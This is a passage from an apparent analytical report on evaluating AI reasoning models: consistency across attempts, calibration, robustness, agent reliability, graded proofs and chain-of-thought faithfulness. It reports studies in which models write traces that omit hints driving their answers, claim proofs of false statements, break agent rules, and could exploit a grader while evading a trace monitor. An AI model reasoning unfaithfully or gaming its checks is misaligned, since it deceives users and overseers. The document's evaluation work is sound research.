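The team tested 18 models. The top five all scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and 100% on family pass@4, which requires only success within four attempts, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 score, at 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. With only 136 families, a gap of a few points between two models could be due to chance.

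Astra was more consistent than its 97.8% accuracy on single attempts would suggest. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978 to the power of 16). It did so in 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in the other 7.6%, where it got very roughly three answers in ten wrong.

This also weakens a common argument about long tasks. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on each step can still fail most tasks with many steps, because small error rates compound. At 97.8% per step, a model would fail more than half of all 32-step tasks. But that calculation assumes that every step is equally risky. If the risk is concentrated in certain kinds of step, such as reading a diagram, the model will do much better than calculated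 on tasks without those steps and worse on tasks full of them.

Misreading an image accounted for 73% of wrong answers. These errors include misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Images account for so many errors partly because 316 of the 544 prompts include one, but those prompts were still about twice as likely to produce a wrong answer as text-only prompts, or more than twice if some of the other errors also came from image prompts. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text and symbols. Looking at the text-only prompts separately would better show how reliably a model reasons.

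Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the exam, below the best models. Their score is probably a little high, because the team kept only seeds that at least three of four raters answered correctly.

The rule for choosing questions had the opposite effect on the models. The team tried each seed four times on each of five models, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Suppose the models always solve 900 of 1,000 easy questions and fail one time in ten on the other 100. Their true error rate is 1%. The rule removes those 900 questions and keeps about 88 of the others, so the error rate on the resulting test is 10%. Astra's score of 92.4% on Humanity's First Exam therefore doesn't mean that it is unreliable on 7.6% of everyday questions. Humanity's Last Exam has a similar bias because its makers also rejected questions that models could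 already answer, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* explains.

The rule could also affect the ranking. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so OpenAI's models had fewer chances to contribute a failure. If new models share some weaknesses with older ones from the same company, the exam contains more questions that are hard for Gemini and Claude than for GPT. This may explain a little of OpenAI's lead, though probably not all of Astra's 18.7-point lead over Fable 5.2. A fairer rule would use the same number of models from each company, or select questions using models that nobody intends to rank.

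## Do calibration and robustness show anything that accuracy does not?

Measuring more than accuracy usually takes more computation. HELM's robustness tests ran each question several times, and a tester who wants pass^4 needs at least four attempts at every item. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the results give a reader information that accuracy does not. About a year after HELM launched, its team decided that some of its measures were redundant.

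### How HELM slimmed down

*HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, December 2023) introduced a cheaper benchmark that runs on the same software as HELM. It left out the misspellings and other small changes that HELM had used to measure robustness and fairness, because those scores had correlated well with accuracy. It also left out calibration, because many newer models did not give users the probabilities that HELM had treated as confidence.

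Dropping the robustness scores made room for medical licensing questions, legal tasks and translation. This was a good decision if those scores only repeated the accuracy scores.

Calibration was dropped because HELM's way of measuring it had stopped working on many models, not because it seemed redundant. Testers have since worked around this by asking models to state their confidence. HELM's 2022 results gave little reason to think calibration redundant, since more accurate models were better calibrated on one common-sense test and worse calibrated on another.

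A later leaderboard, HELM Capabilities (2025), measures general abilities. Its scenarios include GPQA, the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro, IFEval for following instructions, and WildBench for realistic user requests, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*. In late 2025, HELM's introductory page, which Ecosyste.ms copied, presented it as one of three flagship leaderboards, alongside one for safety and one for models that also take images. HELM's software can still measure more than accuracy, but the examples in Stanford CRFM's documentation are efficiency, bias and toxicity rather than calibration or robustness.

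At least one late leaderboard, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), also left out reasoning. The team turned off thinking where possible and excluded models whose thinking could not be turned off. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM since 1 June 2026, and its leaderboards take no new results. The correlation behind the 2023 decision comes from the 30 models evaluated in 2022, and HELM will not check whether it holds for today's reasoning models.

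### A correlation that is partly built in

HELM scored each item by its worst result across several versions. If the original wording is one of those versions, the robustness score can't be higher than accuracy, so a model with 30% accuracy scores at most 30% on robustness. Weak models therefore get low scores on both measures even if misspellings never change their answers.

The correlation also depends on how widely the models' accuracies vary. Suppose many models have accuracies spread evenly between 20% and 90%. On altered questions, each keeps between 70% and 100% of its accuracy, and the share it keeps is unrelated to how accurate it is. The correlation between accuracy and altered accuracy is 0.96, because the differences in accuracy are much larger than the losses. Among only the models with accuracies between 85% and 90%, the correlation falls to 0.16, even though they lose just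 as large a share of their accuracy as the others.

Robustness can therefore decide the choice between two models with similar accuracy, which is the choice most users face, even when robustness and accuracy are highly correlated across all models. In HELM's 2022 results for HellaSwag, for instance, a Cohere model led TNLG v2 by 1.2 points on the original questions but trailed it by 1.8 points after changes to dialect and similar features.

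HELM Lite's argument also applies only to what Liang and colleagues called the simple measures from 2022. Tests that change the right answer are harder to dismiss. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, GPT-J had an accuracy of 55%, but it scored only 3.6% once the hand-rewritten versions counted. A model that always answers "yes" can get more than half of such a test right, but it fails whenever the rewriting changes the right answer from "yes" to "no". GPT-J was probably doing something close to that, and its accuracy alone would not have shown it.

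### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tested newer models much more thoroughly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They studied agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a database that take a series of actions to finish a task. They based twelve measures, in four groups, on how fields such as aviation and nuclear power define reliability. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

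| Group | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether each run uses the same kinds of action |
| | Action order | Whether each run takes its actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether each run needs similar time, money and tool calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of accuracy left when tools fail |
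| | Environment | Share of accuracy left when data formats and field names change |
| | Prompt | Share of accuracy left when the instructions are paraphrased |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − ECE |
| | Discrimination | AUROC |
| | Brier | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

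If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. It scores 0.36 if it succeeds in four and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

The measures for the mix of actions and for their order can differ. Suppose an agent searches, reads, calculates and answers in one run, and searches, calculates, reads and answers in the next. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the score for mix is 1. Turning one four-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so the score for order is 0.5.

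The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps, with short answers that must match an answer key. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline customer and succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the right state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the team used the other 26.

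Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The team also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In separate runs, they made tools fail or changed the format of the data, for example from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, they showed the agent a record of its work and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also judged whether the agent had broken any rules, such as changing a booking without permission.

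### What changed in two years

Accuracy rose steadily over the period, while overall reliability, an average that leaves out safety, rose only a little. The details differ by benchmark:

| | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | Barely improved | Improved moderately |
| Outcome consistency | Low | Low |
| Calibration | Better in recent models | Better in recent Claude models, but overconfidence remains severe |
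| Discrimination | Flat, and worse in some recent models | Improved, but mostly still close to chance |
| Effect of paraphrasing | Large drops for several models | Small for most leading models |
| Effect of faults and new formats | Small | Very small |

Agents also took similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order, and on GAIA their resource use for the same task varied a lot. Recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench.

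Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the team's online summary, concludes that better task performance is not enough to make agents dependable. The low outcome consistency supports this, because it means agents often fail at tasks they have shown they can do. The nearly flat trend in overall reliability is weaker evidence.

Most models already scored close to the maximum of 1 for robustness to faults and to new formats. These scores had almost no room to improve, which limited how much any average that included them could rise.

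The fault test was probably also too gentle. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, but in Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent gets an error only if all three retries fail, which happens in 10.5% of faults, or about 2% of all calls. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, an agent making ten calls per task would see no errors in about four out of five tasks.

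Outcome consistency has a different problem, because it can stay the same or fall even when an agent becomes much more accurate. An agent that succeeds in 10% of its attempts at every task scores about 0.64, because it nearly always fails. If it improves to 50%, its score drops to about 0, and it returns to about 0.64 only at 90%.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. That is plausible, but part of the reason may be that some small models fail reliably, which also counts as consistency. The team gives the same explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks.

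### Better calibrated, but no better at spotting failures

An agent that always states the same high confidence becomes better calibrated just by succeeding more often, while its discrimination stays at chance. On GAIA, calibration improved but discrimination did not, which fits this pattern. Some models may also have become more cautious, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident there. But accuracy can't account for all differences in calibration, since two models with almost the same accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam had very different calibration errors.

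Discrimination improved on τ-bench and stagnated on GAIA, but confidence was still more useful on GAIA. Most agents would have been somewhat more accurate on GAIA if they had skipped the tasks they were least sure about. On τ-bench, skipping those tasks helped most agents no more than skipping tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An airline that wanted to send doubtful refunds to a human would get little help from the other agents' confidence, however accurate those agents were.

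The τ-bench figures are also noisy. An agent that succeeds at 85% of 26 tasks fails at only about four, and its AUROC depends on how its confidence on those four compares with its confidence on the rest.

Faulty tasks distort some measures more than others. When the team compared all 50 airline tasks with the 26 sound ones, predictability improved the most on the sound set, especially calibration. Calibration also improved on the revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

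### Paraphrases still separate the models

Robustness to paraphrasing varied more between models than the other kinds of robustness did, and it also depended on the task. A slight misreading often does no harm on τ-bench, where an agent has only a few valid actions, but on GAIA it can lead the agent to a different web search, and the error then grows in later steps.

Some of the paraphrases were not really equivalent to the originals. In one GAIA-style example, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase names Paris directly, which removes most of the reasoning. Other paraphrases may have lost details that an agent needed. The only filter the paper describes removed paraphrases shorter than ten characters.

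This makes the size of any one model's drop uncertain. It affects comparisons between models less, because the team wrote the paraphrases once and reused them. A paraphrase that lost an essential detail should have lowered every agent's score, so the large differences between agents probably reflect real differences in how they handle informal instructions.

### Would better models make these measures redundant?

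Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability if that accuracy is below 100%. One may fail at a fixed set of tasks that its developers can identify, while the other fails at different tasks each time. In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that models will become reliable as they become more capable. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and that it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating 100% confidence, but reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy. Current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

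The reply is right about today's agents, but the objection gets stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%. At 80% accuracy, the steady and erratic models were 39 points apart on pass^4. At 98% accuracy, they would score 98% and 92%, only 6 points apart. Consistency then adds less to a ranking, but it can still matter to a user, because the erratic model would fail at least once in four attempts on four times as many jobs as the steady one.

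Even perfect accuracy on a fixed set of questions does not guarantee robustness, because a model that has memorised the answers could still fail when the numbers in the questions change.

The Princeton results are also limited to two benchmarks, with one agent set-up for each, and a different set-up might have changed them considerably. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, so the study does not cover the leading models of late 2026. The tasks also depend on more than reasoning. For example, a GAIA agent may give different answers on different days because a web page has changed. The findings about confidence and paraphrasing probably apply better to ordinary reasoning tests than the findings about the order of actions or the use of resources do.

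### Which measures a tester could drop

Scores on misspelled questions add little information beyond accuracy when ranking models of very different strength, so HELM Lite's decision was reasonable. The fault and format tests also add almost nothing at their current difficulty, because almost every agent passes them. Testers should make them harder or leave them out.

Calibration adds a lot on hard tests. It adds least when all the models are highly accurate and state high confidence, because the gaps between confidence and accuracy are then small. Discrimination is worth reporting wherever a model makes enough mistakes to measure it, because neither accuracy nor calibration shows whether a user can find those mistakes. Testing with paraphrased questions is most useful for open-ended tasks, and testing with changes that alter the correct answer is useful wherever a model could be using a shortcut.

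Most of these measurements take little extra work. Asking the model for its confidence adds a line to the prompt and provides the data to measure both calibration and discrimination. A tester who already runs each question several times to reduce sampling error can measure consistency from the same runs. Only the altered questions need many additional runs, and a tester on a small budget could reserve them for models whose accuracies are within a few points of each other.

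## Is the written reasoning sound, and did it produce the answer?

A tester has to read the reasoning trace to measure process fidelity, but not to measure calibration, consistency or robustness. Process fidelity has two parts, sound steps and faithfulness to what led the model to its answer, and a trace can have one without the other.

Suppose a user asks whether 221 is prime, and the prompt includes a note saying that it isn't. The model answers "no" because of the note, then writes that 221 = 13 × 17. The steps are valid because this factorization is a complete proof, but the trace is unfaithful because it omits the note that determined the answer.

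Now suppose the question is whether 223 is prime. The model writes that no prime up to 11 divides 223, and concludes that 223 is prime. The answer is right, and the model did reach it this way, so the trace is faithful. But the derivation is invalid because the model never tries 13, and the same method would wrongly classify 221, which is 13 × 17, as prime.

### Who marks the steps

People mark reasoning either by grading a whole solution, as olympiad judges do on a scale from 0 to 7, or by looking for the first false step. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) used the second method on solutions to physics problems. False claims about the problem, the physics, the mathematics or the solution's own earlier steps counted as errors, but abandoned approaches and plausible claims left unproved did not. In a trial, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on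 whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on exactly where the first one was.

Expert marking is slow, so developers also train models to score steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in mathematics solutions and trained a model to predict the chance that each step is correct. The score for a whole solution is the product of those chances, so a solution with ten steps that are each 98% likely to be correct scores 0.98^10, or about 82%.

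Later methods replace the human labels with automatic ones. They have a model continue many times from a given step and count how many continuations reach the right final answer. This is cheaper, but it measures whether a step leads to right answers instead of whether it is valid. In the cyclist problem, the invalid step "average the two speeds" would get a perfect score because it leads to the right answer, 15 km/h, every time.

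Proof checkers are the strictest way to grade a proof, but the model has to write the proof in a formal language such as Lean. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), which describes the mathematics testing platform MathArena, uses a checker that also stops a model from altering the statement it has to prove.

A checker examines only the formal proof, which may differ from the written solution that a person reads. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that adds a judge to compare the two. If the written solution contains an argument that the formal proof lacks, the judge marks the proof as incomplete. The judge's comparison is not formally verified, so it could miss a mismatch.

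### Process-verified accuracy

A tester can combine both kinds of marking by giving credit only when the answer is right and the derivation is sound. The result is process-verified accuracy. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems:

| | Sound derivation | Faulty derivation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Accuracy is 80%, and process-verified accuracy is 64%. The share of right answers with a sound derivation is 64 out of 80, which is also 80%, so each percentage in a report needs a stated denominator. A second model with 75 right answers out of 100, 70 of them with sound derivations, would be less accurate than the first, but its process-verified accuracy would be 6 points higher.

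Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) calculated a similar score, "derivation-adjusted accuracy", in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They collected 3,528 solutions by 11 models to competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A right answer received no credit if the model used a shortcut at the step the problem was meant to test, such as guessing a formula, or recalling an answer and checking only that it fits. Three language models judged the solutions without seeing the answer key, and their majority vote decided whether a solution had used a shortcut.

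| Model | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Right answers that used a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 34.8% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 37.5% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 33.1% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 44.1% |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first place to third and Gemini from fifth to second. Part of Gemini's rise may come from the judging rules. Gemini was one of the three judges, and no model judged its own solutions. Gemini therefore lost credit only if both of the other judges objected, while GPT-5.5 lost credit if any two of the three did.

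Ren and colleagues call their shortcut rates lower bounds because the judges missed 39% of the shortcuts human experts had found. But the judges also flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean. At those error rates, if 100 of 1,000 solutions used a shortcut, the judges would catch 61 of them and wrongly flag 153 others, so the reported rate would be about twice the true one. The reported rate would be too low only if more than about 30% of solutions used a shortcut. The judges seem to raise fewer false alarms on easy problems, where they flagged only 2.2% of solutions, so the published rates could be too high or too low.

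A shortcut can also be sound. In one problem, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model searched for the answer instead of using number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves the answer correct. Their score therefore measures whether a model used the intended kind of reasoning, which is not quite the same as step validity.

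Yeadon and colleagues' data give a more direct measure of validity. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, for 237 solutions in total. Of these, 154 (65%) had the right answer, but 24 of the 154 contained a false step. If any false step disqualifies a solution, process-verified accuracy is 130 out of 237, or 55%.

Only two of those 24 errors made the argument for the answer fail. Of the rest, eight were in passages that the model later repaired or that only explored an idea, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that didn't affect the answer. In one of the two solutions where the argument failed, the question asked which way a resonance frequency of a violin moves when a mute is on the bridge. The model argued that the *amplitude* falls, and answered "down". The frequency does fall, but because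 the mute adds mass. If only those two solutions lose credit, process-verified accuracy is 64%, almost the same as accuracy.

The same three models therefore reach between 1% and 21% of their right answers improperly, depending on the study and the marking rule. The studies cover different subjects, and GPT-5.5 and Claude used far fewer shortcuts in physics than in mathematics, but the treatment of missing justification probably matters more. Yeadon and colleagues do not penalise an unproved but plausible claim, whereas Ren and colleagues penalise a model for stating a formula it should have derived. Process-verified accuracy means little unless the tester says how the marking treats gaps and repaired errors.

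Models told to avoid shortcuts seldom replace them with sound derivations. Ren and colleagues gave three of the models increasingly strict instructions, with permission to say that they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. Derivation-adjusted accuracy also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost marks had come from shortcuts, but the models also lost marks on some problems that they could solve properly.

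### Graded proofs in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, the best reasoning models matched top human competitors on contests that ask only for a number, but models did much worse when people graded their proofs. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had 11 models write full proofs for the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, four times each. Two experts marked each proof out of 7. The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%, and seven of the 11 scored below 5%.

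Flawed logic was the most common fault. Models also called crucial steps trivial, or assumed that a pattern in a few small cases always held. Generalizing this way often works when only the final number counts. One model, QwQ, correctly found that every even number satisfied the condition in a problem, then gave only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards one clearly marked answer. Olympiad problems are harder than those in the number-only contests, so the gap in scores overstated how much worse the models were at proof than at finding answers.

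That gap had largely closed a year later. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 olympiad, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%. Three language models graded those proofs, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the human grades of 2025, but lenient grading is unlikely to explain most of the rise. Dekoninck and colleagues have since retired the test and their other competition benchmarks because of saturation and possible contamination.

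The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad gives stronger evidence. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models scored 30 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) used a stricter rule, which gives 7 points for a complete argument and 0 if any step it depends on is unproved. Claude Fable 5 completed the contest under that rule. A different model audited each proof, and three past medallists reviewed the audits.

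The standard is harder to set for research problems. Nature describes a test in which specialists assessed four AI systems' answers to ten research-level problems. Like mathematics journals, the specialists accepted proofs whose flaws were minor and easy to patch. Scientific American reports that some answers were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain.

MathArena now draws its problems from recent research papers. One set asks for a final answer and another for a formal proof in Lean. A third asks the model to prove a statement that is actually false. These are the scores on the September 2026 editions:

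| Model | Final answers | False statements | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 82.7% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.7% | 49.7% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 76.7% | 47.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.2% | 63.5% | 17.0% |

The top three models rank in opposite orders on formal proofs and final answers. This is only weak evidence that they differ in rigour, because the two sets contain different problems, writing Lean is a separate skill, and with 53 formal problems each formal score has a standard error of about 7 points. For the same reasons, the formal score is not a process-verified version of the final-answer score.

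On the false statements, a model gets 3 points for saying that the statement is false, 2 for saying that it has no proof or has changed the statement, 1 for changing the statement without saying so, and 0 for claiming to have proved it. A model that always said it had no proof would score 67%, which is more than Gemini 4 Argon scored. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement in its 168 responses on the August edition. It called the statement false in 77 of them and said it could not prove it in the other 91. The models of 2025 had almost always claimed a proof.

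### Planted hints and damaged traces

A sound proof can still be unfaithful, as in the 221 example. Testers can't directly see what led a model to its answer, so they change something and observe the effect.

In a hint test, the model answers a question, then answers it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a different option. Among the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, the score is the percentage whose reasoning trace mentions the hint. If the model switches on 40 of 200 questions and 10 of those 40 traces mention the hint, the score is 25%.

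Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They rearranged the solved examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, and their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern. Anthropic used more explicit hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

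*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open reasoning models and six kinds of hint, and found that the rate varies systematically with the model's design, its training and the kind of hint. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates. When a user's suggestion changed the answer of the open model Qwen3-14B, the trace acknowledged the suggestion in 57% to 76% of cases, depending on the question set. This doesn't necessarily mean that models have become more faithful, because the study used only one kind of hint, a user's openly stated opinion, and counted mentions by searching for particular words.

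Other tests alter the trace instead of the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut traces short and made the model answer at once, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model apparently didn't need the part that was cut or altered. Answers changed much more on some tasks than on others, and larger models often relied on their traces less.

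Jia and Mu (2026) ran a large corruption test in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. A language model then judged whether the continuation had ignored the error, openly corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer. These are the results for Google's Gemma 2, a small model from 2024:

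| Questions | Accuracy before the test | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more often it followed the error. The table alone doesn't establish that difficulty was the cause, because only the school arithmetic had wrong numbers, while the other questions had errors such as a false claim or a reversed conclusion. So Jia and Mu also put wrong numbers into harder arithmetic problems, and the model followed 64.5% of those errors. The split between ignored and corrected errors is much less reliable, because rewording the judge's instructions changed the share of unfollowed errors classed as "ignored" from 4% to 89%.

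It is less clear how far this applies to today's leading models. All three models in the study were small, and testers can't easily run the experiment on a commercial model whose developer hides the full trace.

### When the tests mislead

An unmentioned hint may have had little or no effect. Suppose that, in the example with 40 switched answers, rerunning the questions without a hint would have moved 12 answers to the same options by chance. The hint then caused about 28 of the switches, and if all 10 mentions came from those, the true rate is 36% instead of 25%. Anthropic's team corrected for chance switches, and any tester can estimate them with a second run without the hint. Chance is unlikely to explain the lowest scores, because a perfectly faithful model would score 25% only if three-quarters of the switches had nothing to do with the hint.

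Even a hint that changes an answer may not be the main reason for it. If a model was almost evenly split between two options, a hint with a small effect could change its answer, and the reasons in the trace could still account for most of its support for that answer.

An unchanged answer may only mean that the trace was redundant. Suppose a tester changes "40 km" to "50 km" in a trace about the cyclist. The question still says that the second leg took 2 hours at 20 km/h, so the model can work out 40 km again and answer 15 km/h. The original trace may have accurately described the model's calculation. A trace can be accurate even if the model could have answered without it, so Jia and Mu go too far in concluding that on easy tasks the trace carries no signal for someone monitoring the model.

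A *changed* answer is also limited evidence, because it means the model used the altered step, but the trace may still leave out something important. If the note about 221 led the model to write steps towards "no", and those steps then led to the answer, the trace would pass a corruption test but fail a hint test.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measure reliance in more detail in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. They work out which earlier steps each step logically needs, then use the model's probabilities to estimate how much it relied on those steps and how much on the rest of the trace:

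unfaithfulness = reliance on steps that are not needed / total reliance on earlier steps

Less faithful traces tended to have more uncertain answers, but unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently linked to correctness, so accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of faithfulness. The measure counts only reliance on earlier steps and takes the question as given, so it could give a good score to a trace that never mentions a hint in the question.

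*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares tests that edit the trace with tests that make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step. It finds that the two kinds of faithfulness these tests measure are "related but asymmetric", so a good result on one does not establish the other. It also notes that researchers' examples of known faithfulness are tied to particular tasks, so it is hard to tell which test is right in general.

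*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that needs no planted hint. The tester changes the factor given as decisive in the trace and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. For example, if the trace gives an applicant's low income as the reason for rejecting a loan, the model should reconsider when the income is high. The test works well for decisions that rest on a few clear factors, but less well for long proofs.

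### Does faithfulness matter if every step checks out?

For mathematics, there is a good case that it doesn't matter whether the written reasoning produced the answer. A proof establishes its conclusion regardless of how the author found it, and 221 = 13 × 17 is true even if a note prompted the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a related view from Levy and colleagues, that a trace may be best seen as an "externalized computational state", something like working memory on paper, rather than a message to a reader. On that view, expecting a trace to explain the model at all is a mistake.

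True statements in written reasoning are much weaker evidence of what produced the answer when they don't settle it. Suppose a model that screens job applicants writes five true statements about a candidate and concludes "reject", when five other true statements might have supported "accept". A reader could check every statement without learning that the model rejected the candidate because of age.

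Faithfulness also helps people predict what a model will do next. If the note determined the answer about 221, a false note might produce a wrong answer about 223, and readers couldn't foresee that from the flawless proof about 221. The same concern applies to safety monitoring, where one model reads another's traces for signs of misbehaviour, because a model that exploits a flaw in its grader may write a trace with no false steps.

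Emmons and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to do the task. Jia and Mu's results fit this, since Gemma followed its trace much more on hard problems. But a trace the model needs may still be incomplete, and Boppana and colleagues found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Faithfulness seems safe to ignore when a proof checker can verify the whole argument and the only question is whether the conclusion is true, but it needs a separate test in hiring, medicine or law.

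### Training for faithfulness without losing accuracy

Sivakumaran and colleagues tested whether faithfulness and accuracy compete. A model writes a trace, and the researchers cut it at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three other models continue the trace from each cut. The first model earns a reward whenever one of them reaches the same answer it did, whether or not that answer is correct, so it learns to write traces that lead to its answers.

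The table shows their results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four sets of reasoning questions. The last two columns run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the answers depended more on the trace.

| Training | Accuracy | Traces that mention the hint | Cut-trace test | Inserted-mistake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Rewards for right answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
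| Rewards for traces others can follow | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Rewards for mentioning the hint | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Followable traces, then separate training on answers | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Rewarding right answers made the model more accurate but less faithful on all three tests, and rewarding followable traces had the opposite effect. Adding the two rewards together improved neither accuracy nor faithfulness. The team instead trained the model for followable traces first, then trained it separately on the final answers, excluding the trace text from that second stage. The resulting model did better than the original on every measure.

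This version was still 1 point less accurate than the one trained only for right answers, but it mentioned the hint 4.8 points more often. Some of these differences may be noise, because one question set had only 120 questions and the hint test uses only those on which the answer changed. However, a second model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, showed much the same pattern. Liu and colleagues also improved faithfulness by their own measure without reducing accuracy, so the trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness seems to depend on how developers train the model.

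Rewarding the model for mentioning the hint worked worst. It produced by far the best score on the hint test, but lowered accuracy by almost 5 points and made the answers depend less on the trace. The model had learned to acknowledge hints without becoming more faithful in other ways, so a developer who trains on one faithfulness test needs a different one to check whether the training worked.

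## What does agreement between verifiers show?

The verifiers that score written reasoning make mistakes. In Ren and colleagues' study, three language models missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found. A tester who doubts one verifier can run a second, but how much a matching verdict confirms the first depends on whether the two verifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

### What each verifier can miss

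| Verifier | What a pass means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The final answer matches the key | Faulty derivations and wrong keys |
| Unit tests | The code gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Errors on other inputs |
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | A formal statement that differs from the intended problem |
| Step-scoring model | The steps look like ones that scored well in training | Invalid steps that usually lead to right answers |
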